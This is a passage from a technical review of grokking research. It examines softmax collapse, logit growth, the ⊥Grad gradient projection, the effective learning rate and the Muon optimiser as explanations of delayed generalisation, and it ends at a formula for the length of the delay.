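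These results concern linear models, so we can't use them to predict which loss will do better on modular addition. If anything, a smaller margin would be a reason to expect StableMax to generalise worse. The results are relevant here because they show that swapping the loss does more than remove a rounding error.

A more direct alternative explanation is how fast the logits grow. In Lyu and colleagues' analysis, the lazy phase lasts so long without weight decay because the logits grow only with the logarithm of training time. By the same rough argument, a loss that falls as a power of the logits, as it does with StableMax, lets them grow as a power of training time. A network trained with StableMax could then leave the lazy phase much sooner, even without rounding errors. Adam reduces the difference in logit growth between the two losses, but only while the gradients are large compared with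 its constant ε.

In ordinary training, where rounding is less likely to be the main problem, StableMax did about as well as softmax or worse. Prieto and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, a language model, for one pass through the WikiText-103 dataset. The correct next token was among the model's top five predictions 60.5 per cent of the time with softmax cross-entropy and 51.9 per cent with StableMax. On the image dataset ImageNet, StableMax reduced accuracy from 69.3 to 65.9 per cent, while on the smaller CIFAR datasets the two losses were about equal.

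Collapse happens in language models, but it affects a minority of tokens. *Grokking or Glitching?* examined a model with 110 million parameters and found that about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens in each training step had a loss of exactly zero. Many of these tokens, such as "org" after "example.", were highly predictable. Correcting the rounding on about 3 per cent of tokens seems unlikely to explain StableMax's drop of more than eight percentage points, which probably comes from the different shape of its loss.

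*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* compares StableMax with a version of cross-entropy that avoids the rounding error, on addition modulo 31 with weight decay. With StableMax, test accuracy averaged 95.6 to 97.4 per cent, depending on ε and precision, and the logit margins reached the thousands. With the corrected cross-entropy, test accuracy averaged at least 98.9 per cent. Accuracy often varied by several percentage points between seeds, so the difference in accuracy is less certain than the difference in margins.

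An appendix by Prieto and colleagues describes a result that hints at the effect of rounding and isolates it better than StableMax does, because it changes the arithmetic without changing the loss function. They rewrote PyTorch's log-softmax function using simple operations and let PyTorch work out the gradient step by step, without its official GPU code. Networks kept learning after the loss had reached exactly zero and did better on grokking tasks than with the official function, though learning still stopped eventually. Prieto and colleagues regarded the difference as a quirk of PyTorch and reported no detailed results.

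### Why collapse does not account for the delay

Most delayed generalisation happens in networks that have not undergone softmax collapse. For example, Nanda and colleagues trained networks with weight decay and a higher-precision loss, and Prieto and colleagues trained theirs with StableMax. Both sets of networks generalised late.

Softmax collapse can delay generalisation if the logits are too large from the start. Prieto and colleagues reproduced an MNIST experiment with cross-entropy in which the initial weights are 100 times their usual size, and the softmax collapsed on nearly every training example from the start. Without weight decay, the share of collapsed examples eventually reached 100 per cent and test accuracy stopped improving. With weight decay, the weights shrank until the share began to fall, and test accuracy then rose. At least part of the delay in that experiment was therefore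 the time weight decay took to bring the logits back into a range where float32 could register a gradient.

Networks trained on modular addition normally start with small logits, so they have to memorise the training set before rounding errors in the softmax can stop them learning. Prieto and colleagues attribute these networks' late generalisation to naive loss minimisation, in which training lowers the loss by scaling up all the logits without changing any prediction. They argue that this scaling delays generalisation long before it causes a rounding error.

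## 2025: growth of the logits as the reason generalisation is late

Prieto and colleagues argue that once a network classifies every training example correctly, naive loss minimisation takes up most of each update and leaves little to improve the network's answers to new examples. Formally, a change $d$ to the weights $\theta$ is a direction of naive loss minimisation if, for some $c > 1$ and every input $x$,

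$$f(\theta + d; x) = c\, f(\theta; x)$$

and the change lowers the training loss.

### Why growing the weights lowers the loss

In a homogeneous network, enlarging every weight by the same proportion is such a change once the training set is fitted. To see how much it lowers the loss, differentiate $f(c\theta; x) = c^L f(\theta; x)$ with respect to $c$ and set $c$ to 1. For every logit $z_k$ this gives Euler's identity:

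$$\theta \cdot \nabla_\theta z_k = L z_k.$$

Combined with the logit gradients $p_k$ and $p_y - 1$, the chain rule then gives the rate at which the loss $\ell$ on one example changes along the weight vector:

$$\theta \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell = -L\Big(z_y - \sum_k p_k z_k\Big).$$

The bracket is the correct logit minus a probability-weighted average of all the logits. It is positive whenever the correct logit is the highest, so growing the weights lowers the loss on every example the network gets right.

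For example, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the average is 1.575. If the first answer is correct, the bracket is 0.425, and scaling up every weight of a three-layer network by 1 per cent lowers the loss from 0.408 to about 0.395. If the second answer is correct, the bracket is −0.575 and the same change raises the loss.

The result no longer holds exactly when the network has bias terms, because multiplying all the parameters by $c$ multiplies a bias in the last layer by $c$ but a product of $L$ weights by $c^L$. This changes their relative sizes, so predictions can change. Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that scaling all the parameters is then not guaranteed to lower the loss. Their networks still have a direction of naive loss minimisation, because scaling up the last layer alone multiplies the logits by a constant.

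### How closely updates follow the weights

Gradient descent doesn't necessarily follow every direction that lowers the loss, so Prieto and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the weight updates and the direction of naive loss minimisation. A cosine of 1 means the two point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. After the networks had fitted the training set, the updates quickly lined up with the weights, especially in later layers, and the cosine reached 0.9 in the output layers. MLPs with and without biases behaved much the same. In a one-layer transformer, the alignment was strongest in the first and last matrices, which turn symbols into features and features into logits.

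The output layer of their MLP has 22,600 weights, and two random vectors with that many entries typically have a cosine of about 0.007, so 0.9 is very high. But an update with a cosine of 0.9 still turns the weight vector, because its component at right angles to the weights is 44 per cent as long as the whole update.

The alignment of the gradient with the weights doesn't by itself show that growth delays generalisation. Lyu and Li, and separately Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky, had proved that this alignment develops in homogeneous networks in the long run, as the direction of the weights settles. A network that had already generalised could therefore show it too.

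### Removing the growth from the gradient

Prieto and colleagues therefore designed a method, ⊥Grad (read "ortho-grad"), that removes the part of the gradient parallel to the weights:

$$\nabla_\perp \mathcal{L} = \nabla \mathcal{L} - \frac{\theta \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}}{\theta \cdot \theta}\,\theta.$$

Suppose a network has two weights, (2, 1), and a gradient of (−3, −4). The dot product of the two is −10 and the squared norm of the weights is 5, so the parallel part of the gradient is −2 times (2, 1), or (−4, −2). Subtracting this part from the gradient leaves (1, −2), which is perpendicular to the weights. The cosine between the ordinary update and the weights is 0.89, close to the highest values in the real networks.

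| One step at a learning rate of 0.1 | New weights | Norm (2.24 before) | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | (2.3, 1.4) | 2.69 | 4.8° |
| ⊥Grad | (1.9, 1.2) | 2.25 | 5.7° |

The ordinary step increases the norm by 20 per cent, while the ⊥Grad step increases it by 0.5 per cent. Both steps turn the weights by a similar angle, so most of the benefit of using ⊥Grad with plain gradient descent has to build up over many steps. If the weights don't grow, the logits grow less, so the gradient stays larger and each later step turns the weights further.

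A small enough descent step using the projected gradient still lowers the loss, unless the projected gradient is zero. This is because its dot product with the full gradient equals its own squared length.

Prieto and colleagues used SGD with the projection to train a one-layer transformer on subtraction modulo 113, without weight decay. The transformer reached 100 per cent test accuracy within 400 steps and never had an overfitting phase. Networks in this setting usually make no progress on the test set without weight decay.

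They also trained an MLP with ⊥Grad and with AdamW at several strengths of weight decay. Stronger decay shortened the delay until, at 8, it prevented the network from generalising fully. ⊥Grad generalised sooner than the best of these runs, and it reached perfect training and test accuracy at almost the same time. This comparison is more informative about the delay than the one with unregularised training, because the runs with weaker decay did eventually generalise, while the unregularised networks did not generalise at all.

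### ⊥Grad on other tasks

On ordinary tasks, where delayed generalisation isn't the main problem, Prieto and colleagues found little difference between ⊥Grad and standard training, except on CIFAR-100.

| Dataset | Standard training | ⊥Grad |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.0% | 62.7% |
| ImageNet | 69.3% | 69.0% |
| WikiText-103 (correct token in top five) | 60.5% | 59.6% |

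*Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration* (2025) also found no gain in accuracy on CIFAR-10, in tests focused on small training sets. But ⊥Grad lowered the test loss and made the networks' confidence match their accuracy more closely. Both effects are roughly what one would expect if ⊥Grad mostly limits the size of the logits.

*Orthogonal Gradient Constraints Shape Noisy-Label Memorization Dynamics* (2026) used small samples of MNIST in which some labels were deliberately wrong. In an MLP, test accuracy rose from 64.0 per cent with Adam to 67.7 per cent with the projection. In a convolutional network, it rose from 52.2 to 69.0 per cent. With 500 training images, the gradient had a clear component along the weights, and the projection kept the weight norm lower. With more data, the gradient was already almost at right angles to the weights, and the projection made less difference.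 On CIFAR-10, the projection did not stop the network from eventually memorising the wrong labels.

These gains only partly support the argument about logits. Naive loss minimisation is supposed to dominate training after a network fits its training set perfectly. But the convolutional network trained with the projection, which had the better test accuracy, reached only 71.2 per cent training accuracy, compared with 96.8 per cent with Adam.

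In *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency*, Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher (2026) trained MLPs on addition modulo 113 and switched ⊥Grad on at a random point between epochs 5,000 and 20,000. The MLPs generalised 39 to 44 epochs later on average, depending on numerical precision. Applying ⊥Grad at epochs 50, 100 and 150 instead had no visible effect.

This is not a clean replication, so the early failure may not count against the 400-step result. Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher describe the method as adding large constants to the loss, and mention the projection only in a footnote. Adding a constant to the loss does not change its gradient in exact arithmetic. They also report using 100,000 pairs of numbers, although only 12,769 distinct pairs exist modulo 113. If they drew those pairs at random from the usual range and then split them 60 to 40, about 99 per cent of the test pairs would also be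 in the training set, and test accuracy would barely measure generalisation.

### Shorter codes for the same numbers

If naive loss minimisation begins once the training set is fitted, making the training set harder to memorise should shorten the time a network spends in that state. Prieto and colleagues tested this by changing the input encoding. The usual encoding uses 226 inputs for a pair of numbers modulo 113. They instead gave each number a distinct random code of 14 binary digits, so each pair needs only 28 inputs.

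The network then learned modular addition without regularisation, and training and test accuracy rose together, as in an ordinary machine learning task. The codes were random, so they contained no information about which numbers are close to each other or how to add them.

This is good evidence that modular addition doesn't inherently cause a delay, but weaker evidence about the logits. With 200 units in the first hidden layer, the change cuts that layer's weights from 45,200 to 5,600 and makes all the numbers share them, so changing a weight for one number affects many others. The network therefore also starts with different features, and in the theory of Kumar and colleagues the delay depends on how well those features suit the labels. The delay can also vanish only because memorisation takes longer.

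### Weight decay, squared error and large initial weights

On this account, weight decay works because it shrinks the weights along the same direction in which naive loss minimisation grows them. Prieto and colleagues think its main roles are to prevent this growth and the rounding errors that follow. They use the same idea to explain why L1 regularisation often fails in transformers. Naive loss minimisation enlarges big weights more than small ones, but an L1 penalty shrinks them all by the same amount, so it may be too weak to hold back the big ones.

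They explain the delay under weight decay as a trade-off between the classification loss and an L2 penalty. If the penalty has coefficient $\lambda'$, growth along the weights stops paying off when

$$L \,\Big\langle z_y - \sum_k p_k z_k \Big\rangle = \lambda' \lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where the angle brackets denote an average over the training set. Before this point, scaling up the logits lowers the classification loss by more than it raises the penalty. Afterwards, the network can make progress only by turning its weights. In the run they plotted, the classification loss first fell while the penalty rose, and later both fell together.

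This explains the early part of the delay better than the rest. In the run that Nanda and colleagues analysed, the sum of squared weights was already falling during the 8,000 or so steps in which the test loss stayed flat, so the weights were not growing for most of the delay. The logits might still have been growing, since Varma and colleagues saw them rise while the norm fell, but the trade-off between loss and norm doesn't explain that kind of growth.

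With Adam, weight decay also lets the logits grow far past a perfect fit, although it does limit their growth. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, networks trained with a corrected loss, a weight decay of 1 and the default ε levelled off at a logit margin of about 18.4, which corresponds to a loss of about $10^{-8}$. Without weight decay, the margin kept rising.

With squared error, the loss does not keep falling as the logits grow. If the targets are 1 and 0, doubling outputs that already match them raises the loss. Prieto and colleagues use this to explain why others had seen generalisation with squared error and no regularisation. But their own networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise in the same settings. Kumar and colleagues' shallower network generalised with squared error, but late. Something other than unlimited logit growth must therefore be able to delay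 or prevent generalisation.

For large initial weights, they accept much of the lazy-training explanation and add that large logits cause softmax collapse, which can trap a network in the lazy phase. They also multiplied the logits by a constant α, as Kumar and colleagues had done. In shallow networks with squared error, α controlled when the network generalised. In deeper networks, or with cross-entropy and no regularisation, α changed only how soon the network overfitted, and no value they tried led to generalisation.

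### What else the projection changes

The main evidence that logit growth causes the delay comes from ⊥Grad, but ⊥Grad also keeps the weight norm nearly constant. With plain gradient descent, a ⊥Grad step is at right angles to the weights, so by Pythagoras the squared norm grows only by the squared length of the step. When steps are small, ⊥Grad is therefore nearly the same intervention as a norm clamp. In the two-weight example, taking the ordinary step and then shrinking the weights back to their old norm gives (1.91, 1.16), while ⊥Grad gives (1.9, 1.2).

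*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* tested the clamp version on a transformer without layer normalisation, using 20 per cent of the pairs for addition modulo 117. Periodically rescaling the weights to their original norm led to fast and consistent generalisation across seeds. Without rescaling, networks needed strong weight decay to generalise this way. The rescaling worked without projecting the gradient, and the paper attributes the result to the effective learning rate, which is the size of an update relative to the weights.

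⊥Grad keeps the effective learning rate up in the same way, because the weights it updates stay small. In 2021, Byeongho Heo and colleagues used a similar projection to keep weight growth from slowing training. Prieto and colleagues note in an appendix that naive loss minimisation lowers the effective learning rate, but don't explore this in their main experiments. They list the effect of weight decay on the effective learning rate as an open question, and suggest it might explain why generalisation is so sudden. Their other main caveat is that they studied only networks that are at least approximately homogeneous.

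The projection can also enlarge the part of the update that turns the weights. Adam rescales the gradient it receives, so once the projection removes the part parallel to the weights, the rest can take up more of the step. If an optimiser kept every step the same length, and an ordinary step had a cosine of 0.9 with the weights, the projection would make the turning part about 2.3 times as large.

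In *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025) modified the gradient so that training proceeds at the same speed along all its principal directions. This change alone made their networks generalise much faster and, in some cases, skip the plateau completely. They attribute the delay to ordinary gradient descent moving too slowly in some directions, and give no special role to the direction of the weights.

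Fixing the norm is not enough to remove the delay. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* trained networks on addition modulo 59 with weight decay for 800 steps, until they had memorised the training set, and then continued from that state in several ways. Networks left alone took another 4,225 steps to generalise. Those with the norm held at its current value took 7,200, and those with it held about 13 per cent lower took 1,525. So the level of the norm matters, and ⊥Grad may work well because it keeps the norm near its low starting value from the first step. A lower norm also means smaller logits, so this comparison doesn't show which of the two matters. The preprint's main experiment separates them by varying an output temperature while the norm stays fixed.

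Penalising the logits directly also tests the argument without constraining the weights. Prieto and colleagues added the norm of the logits to the loss, and their network generalised without weight decay. However, they present this as a way to induce grokking, not to remove the delay. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) describes a setting in which a linear classifier overfits permanently without a logit penalty but generalises late with one. The delay grows without limit as the penalty weakens towards zero.

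## 2025 to 2026: effective learning rate and the choice of optimiser

⊥Grad and periodic rescaling both stop the weights from growing, which keeps each update large relative to the weights. In July 2025, Clare Lyle and colleagues argued in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* that this ratio, the effective learning rate, largely controls when a network generalises. If the ratio is too low, the network keeps the features it used to memorise the training set. On this account, weight decay helps by shrinking the weights, so that an update of the same size changes their direction more.

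### Update size relative to weight size

The effective learning rate has an exact meaning in a scale-invariant network, whose output stays the same when all its weights grow in proportion. Normalisation layers, which bring a layer's features to a standard size, make parts of a network scale-invariant. Only the direction of those weights matters. For a learning rate $\eta$ and weight norm $\lVert\theta\rVert$, the effective learning rate is

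$$\frac{\eta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}\ \text{for Adam} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\eta}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\ \text{for gradient descent.}$$

The norm is squared for gradient descent because doubling the weights of a scale-invariant network also halves its gradient, and therefore the step. Adam cancels that change. Suppose that at a norm of 10, both optimisers take a step of length 0.1 at right angles to the weights.

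| Weight norm | Turn per step, Adam | Turn per step, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57° | 0.57° |
| 20 | 0.29° | 0.14° |
| 40 | 0.14° | 0.04° |

Steps at right angles to the weights lengthen the weight vector, so without weight decay the turns keep getting smaller. With decay of strength $\lambda$, the norm $r$ settles where growth and shrinkage balance. If each step has length $\eta u$, this happens when $(1-\eta\lambda)^2r^2 + \eta^2u^2 = r^2$, and for small $\eta\lambda$ each step then turns the weights by

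$$\frac{\eta u}{r} \approx \sqrt{2\eta\lambda}\ \text{radians}.$$

A learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1 give a rotation of 2.6° per step, and cutting the decay to 0.1 reduces this to 0.8°. At this balance, the rotation depends only on the product of the two settings, so stronger decay can make up for a lower learning rate.

Using one ratio for the whole network is a simplification, since each block of weights has its own norm. *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (2026) therefore defines a separate effective learning rate for each block.

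### Sweeps with a free and a fixed norm

The rescaling runs were part of a wider experiment in which Lyle and colleagues trained one-block transformers with Adam for a million steps, using a range of learning rates and weight decays. They first let the norm change freely, then periodically rescaled it to its original value. Almost all the models fitted the training set within about 1,000 steps.

When the weight norm was free to change, strong weight decay could compensate for a low learning rate, but the learning rate had the larger effect. Rescaling made generalisation fast and consistent, and it also reduced the effect of weight decay.

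These results fit the effective learning rate account but don't rule out the others. A higher learning rate also speeds up norm reduction, and in Liu and colleagues' formula the delay is proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$. This gives the learning rate and the decay equal influence, so the larger effect of the learning rate is some evidence against the formula. But these transformers had no normalisation layers and weren't scale-invariant, so rescaling the weights also limited the logits.

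The networks with a fixed norm failed completely to generalise once layer normalisation was added, even though this change should have suited the theory better. Lyle and colleagues traced the failure to attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each symbol in the equation counts. Layer normalisation makes the inputs to attention much larger, which concentrates attention on a few symbols and makes it hard to train. A network can correct this by shrinking its attention weights, but not if its norm is fixed.

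Each normalisation layer multiplies its features by trainable scales. When Lyle and colleagues applied weight decay to those scales, the fixed-norm networks generalised. Weight decay therefore had a second role in these transformers, besides keeping the updates large relative to the weights. A high effective learning rate makes the features change but does not ensure that they improve.

In a more direct test, they trained a fixed-norm network with decaying scales at a learning rate too low for grokking, in some runs for several hundred thousand steps, and then raised the rate. Raising it to 0.01 changed which hidden units were active and led to generalisation, while raising it to 0.001 did neither. The weight matrices kept the same norm throughout, so a falling norm can't explain when these networks generalised.

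They found a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where networks trained first on a small part of the data usually perform worse than those trained on all of it from the start. Repeatedly raising the learning rate at a fixed norm removed this disadvantage. Without the fixed norm, updates of similar size changed the features less.

Update size also complicates the evidence for lazy training. Kumar and colleagues shortened the delay by multiplying a network's output by a small constant α. With plain gradient descent, this multiplier changes the size of the weight updates, so experimenters compensate by dividing the learning rate by α². Adam already normalises for gradient size, so the same adjustment makes its steps much larger. At an α of 0.15, it would raise the learning rate 44-fold.

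*Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) found that transformers with a smaller α grokked sooner when the learning rate was adjusted, as the lazy-training theory predicts, but later when it was held constant. Some of the apparent effect of laziness in transformers may therefore come from larger steps.

### Orthogonalised updates

Adam sets the step size for each weight separately. Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats the gradient of a layer as a matrix and gives every direction in it equal strength. Take the gradient

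$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 2.0 & 1.8 \\ 1.8 & 2.0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix stretches the vector (1, 1) by a factor of 3.8 and the vector (1, −1) by a factor of 0.2. These factors are its singular values. A gradient descent step changes the layer's response to the first vector 19 times as much as its response to the second. Orthogonalisation keeps both directions and sets both singular values to 1:

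$$\frac{3.8}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\frac{0.2}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If this gradient stayed steady, Adam would move all four weights by the same amount, because all four entries are positive. This update would not change the response to (1, −1), so Adam can leave a weak direction in the gradient out of its update entirely.

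Orthogonalising a matrix with singular value decomposition $G = U\Sigma V^\top$ gives $UV^\top$. Muon applies this to a running average of the gradients and approximates the result with Newton–Schulz iterations, which are rounds of matrix multiplication (five by default). In the grokking studies that describe their setup in detail, Muon trains only the hidden matrices, while AdamW trains the embeddings and the output layer.

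Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold (2025), in *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking*, compared Muon with AdamW on a parity task and several arithmetic tasks modulo 97. They also varied the network's last step, using ordinary softmax, StableMax or sparsemax, which can assign a probability of exactly zero. On average, networks reached 95 per cent validation accuracy at epoch 102.89 with Muon and 153.09 with AdamW.

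They suggested that Muon might help by avoiding softmax collapse. However, they averaged their results across all tasks and all three softmax functions, so the averages don't show whether Muon's advantage is smaller with StableMax, where rounding is much less of a problem.

### Which part of Muon matters

Muon also multiplies each update by a factor that depends on the layer's shape, which some authors call spectral scaling. Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, tested this factor and orthogonalisation separately, using a one-layer transformer trained on 40 per cent of the table for addition modulo 97. The preprint reports the step at which validation accuracy first reaches 95 per cent and the step after which it stays there until training ends, each averaged over five seeds.

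| Optimiser | First reaches 95% | Stays above 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Full Muon | 1,856 | 1,856 |
| Orthogonalisation only | 1,744 | 1,744 |
| Scaling only | 3,088 | 4,932 |
| AdamW | 2,372 | 4,488 |
| Muon with one iteration | 1,544 | 3,136 |

Wang concluded that the speed-up comes from orthogonalisation. The table also shows that the ranking can reverse depending on whether one measures when accuracy first reaches 95 per cent or when it stays above that level. Muon with a single iteration was the fastest to reach 95 per cent, but it then lost accuracy and took longer than full Muon to stay there. At a learning rate of 0.003, AdamW first reached 95 per cent slightly before Muon (step 838 compared with 881), but Muon stayed above it from an earlier step (6,631 compared with 7,769).

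Muon's apparent stability also varied. In a separate four-seed sweep at the learning rate used in the table, Muon first reached 95 per cent at step 1,856 but stayed there only from step 4,744.

Step size confounds the comparison between orthogonalisation and scaling. An orthogonalised update has roughly the same length however small the gradient is, while the scaling-only version uses the raw running average, which shrinks with the gradient. Removing orthogonalisation therefore made the late steps smaller as well as less even across directions. A cleaner control would have rescaled each raw update to a fixed length without changing the balance between its directions.

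Results on subtraction are also less favourable to Muon. The full version took 8,925 steps to reach the threshold, compared with 5,850 for AdamW. Wang blames the scaling factor. In the preprint's results, Muon without this factor took 5,040 steps with one iteration and 6,230 with five, so only the single-iteration version was faster than AdamW, although Wang writes that the versions without the factor beat both full Muon and AdamW.

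These studies mostly report when a network generalises, rather than the delay between memorising the training set and generalising. *Second-Order Muon Done Right* (2026) reports both for a variant of Muon that also uses the curvature of the loss. On addition modulo 107, the variant memorised the training set by update 68 and generalised at update 220, while ordinary Muon generalised at update 4,520. Nearly all the time saved must have come from shortening the delay. The preprint used only one seed for each modulus.

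### Collapse after grokking

A network that groks quickly can later lose what it has learned. Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026), in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, followed networks for up to 100,000 steps on addition modulo 113. All nine Muon settings they tried generalised and later lost test accuracy, which fell to 0.78 per cent in the worst case, about the level of guessing. Seven AdamW settings also generalised, and four of those later collapsed too.

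This instability affected the estimate of Muon's speed. Janati and colleagues chose the fastest AdamW setting that had stayed stable in their sweep. No Muon setting had stayed stable, so they chose the fastest Muon setting regardless of stability. The median grokking time in these settings was 8,300 steps with AdamW and 5,400 with Muon, a ratio of 1.54. The fastest AdamW run took 6,300 steps, and comparing that run with Muon's median reduces the ratio to 1.17.

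To find out which weights caused the collapse, they combined parts of the network from just before and just after a damaging update. In all five failures they examined, the old output layer still worked with the new features, but the new output layer gave wrong answers even with the old features. AdamW, not Muon, had trained the output layer, so the damaging update came from AdamW. The features still contained the information needed to answer correctly, since new output layers fitted only to training examples reached at least 98.2 per cent accuracy on unseen ones.

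By then, the average feature vector was more than 10,000 units long. A small change to the output weights could therefore add a large constant to some answers' logits on every input. Janati and colleagues linked the problem to rounding errors in cross-entropy. They switched five runs to an accurate version of the loss at step 6,000, and none collapsed by step 100,000. When they instead cut Muon's learning rate tenfold, all five still collapsed. Correcting only the gradient at the damaging step didn't help either, so the rounding errors must have caused the damage earlier.

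Changes to the embeddings, as well as rounding, can cause such collapses. Embedding changes caused all four networks with an added normalisation layer to collapse, even though they were trained with the accurate loss from the start.

### Equal progress in every direction

Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob arrived at an update similar to Muon's from a theory of the delay. They argue that a network soon fits the training set using the directions in which its gradient is large, and generalises only when the slow directions catch up. Egalitarian Gradient Descent therefore replaces a layer's gradient with

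$$(GG^\top)^{-1/2}G = UV^\top.$$

This is the same orthogonalised matrix that Muon approximates, but computed from the current gradient instead of a running average.

Their simplest model is a linear classifier with two features, one with variance 1 and the other with a much smaller variance $\varepsilon$. Only the first feature determines the class. With squared-error loss, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error in a feature's weight by $1-\eta s$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $s$ is the feature's variance. For a learning rate of 0.1 and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the error halves in about 7 steps for the first weight and about 6,900 for the second. A classifier that starts with a large weight on the second feature can soon get the training examples right but continues to fail on test examples for a time proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, even without weight decay.

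The model's faster version divides the gradient by the covariance of the features, which makes both errors shrink at the same rate. The formula for networks wouldn't do that in this model, because the gradient of a classifier with one output is a single vector, and orthogonalising a single vector only sets its length. The analysis therefore illustrates the idea but doesn't cover the update that Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob used on networks.

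They tested that update on two-layer networks with weight decay. Networks trained with it generalised within a few epochs on addition, multiplication and parity, while networks trained with ordinary gradient descent had long plateaus. In the network they examined, which was trained on addition modulo 97, the largest singular value of the gradient stayed far above the smallest throughout training, as the theory requires.

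Much of the advantage on addition may have come from larger steps. A simpler method, which divides each column of the gradient by its length but doesn't equalise the singular values, also generalised much faster than gradient descent on that task. On multiplication, the simpler method had a long plateau, so equalising the singular values does seem to add something. It is less clear whether the solution would have lasted without the switch back to ordinary gradient descent, which in practice happens once the validation loss shows that the network has grokked.

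### Features that change while the loss is flat

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, asked whether a network can learn to generalise while its training loss hardly changes. (Akash Kumar is not the Kumar of the lazy-training paper.) They used orthogonalised hidden updates whose length doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, so the weights can keep moving when the loss is nearly flat.

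The experiment used 20 networks with one hidden layer, trained on 80 per cent of the table for addition modulo 31. The analysis covered steps 4,500 to 12,000, a window chosen before the runs. In every run, all the training answers were correct throughout this period and the training loss stayed near 1.5, varying by less than 8 per cent. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to between 92 and 98 per cent.

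The features changed well before the network's answers did. The share of hidden activity that depended only on the sum a + b grew from about 2 to 12 per cent. At each checkpoint, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan fitted a separate output layer to the training pairs, without putting it into the network. This layer reached 90 per cent accuracy on unseen pairs at step 6,500, more than 3,000 steps before the network did.

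A loss of 1.5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 22 per cent for the correct answer. Softmax collapse requires near certainty, so it can't have delayed generalisation in these runs. The logits weren't growing without limit either. The runs are good evidence that a network can generalise late without softmax collapse or unbounded logit growth.

These results don't separate the weight norm from the effective learning rate as explanations of grokking. The hidden layer started at 24 times its usual scale, and decay alone would have shrunk it about 7.6-fold by step 4,500. Each fixed-length step would then have turned the weights about 7.6 times as far as at the start. The test was also easier than it looks, because the training set contained about four in five of the unseen pairs in reverse order. Learning that order doesn't matter would have been enough to answer most of them.

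Late generalisation doesn't require a flat loss either. In a one-block transformer trained on 20 per cent of the table modulo 113, the loss rose by a median of 33 per cent while accuracy on unseen pairs climbed. The rise in loss depended on a multiplier that gradually shrank the logits. When the multiplier stayed fixed, accuracy still climbed, but the loss fell.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also proved that the features and the accuracy can improve while the loss stays nearly constant. Their theorems apply only to specially constructed starting weights, and the first theorem requires more than half a million hidden units for a modulus of 101.

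### Shortening the delay and explaining it

Muon can shorten the delay, but this doesn't establish what causes the delay with AdamW, because the two optimisers reach different solutions. In the preprint by Wang, the largest singular value when the network generalised was 5.5 with Muon and 15.9 with AdamW. Janati and colleagues found that the features of an AdamW network used the equivalent of about 5 frequency patterns, compared with 326 for a Muon network. Muon may be faster because its solution is easier to reach, or because its steps stay large when gradients are small. In either case, its speed would not be evidence that uneven directions slow AdamW.

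Networks can also generalise when trained with fixed-length steps without orthogonalisation. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's deeper networks did so, though their loss fell as they generalised. Testing whether networks with a wider spread of singular values take longer to generalise would be a better test of the slow-directions theory. These optimiser comparisons used weight decay, so they can't explain why networks without regularisation sometimes never generalise.

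*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) measured the part of the weights that, locally, has no effect on the network's training outputs. On addition modulo 31, across several learning rules, this part ended up smaller in every configuration that grokked than in any that only memorised. This fits the theories of slow norm reduction, and suggests that an optimiser could shorten the delay by removing that part sooner. But generalisation could also have caused it to shrink.

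The effective learning rate has better causal evidence than orthogonalisation, because Lyle and colleagues triggered generalisation by raising the learning rate while keeping the norms of the weight matrices constant. But it isn't a complete explanation. In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026), one setup with a fixed norm and no weight decay generalised in all ten runs on addition modulo 97 but in none of the ten runs on addition modulo 59.

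The effect of the norm also seems too large for the effective learning rate to explain. In the fixed-norm runs of *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, networks held at a norm 15 per cent higher took about 3.3 times as long to generalise, although with Adam the higher norm lowers the effective learning rate by only 13 per cent. Truong and colleagues found that with a weight decay of 3, networks generalised at almost the same norm across a ten-fold range of learning rates. The networks' effective learning rates therefore differed about ten-fold when they generalised, so no single value triggered generalisation in those runs.

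## March to July 2026: predicting the delay and holding the weight norm fixed

Five preprints from between March and July 2026 tried to predict how many steps the delay lasts. One also tested the effect of the weight norm by holding it at different values after memorisation. Networks held at a norm about 50 per cent higher took 19 times as long to generalise. Four of the five preprints share a first author, Truong Xuan Khanh of H&K Research Studio in Hanoi, and have overlapping teams, so those four aren't independent of one another.

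### A formula with measured norms

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (March 2026) starts from Liu and colleagues' idea that the delay is how long weight decay takes to shrink the weights after memorisation.

The preprint works with the squared norm, $V$. Weight decay alone multiplies $V$ by $(1-\eta\lambda)^2$ at each step. Starting from $V_{\text{mem}}$ at memorisation, the squared norm reaches $V_{\text{post}}$, its value after generalisation, in

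$$t \approx \frac{1}{2\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_{\text{post}}}$$

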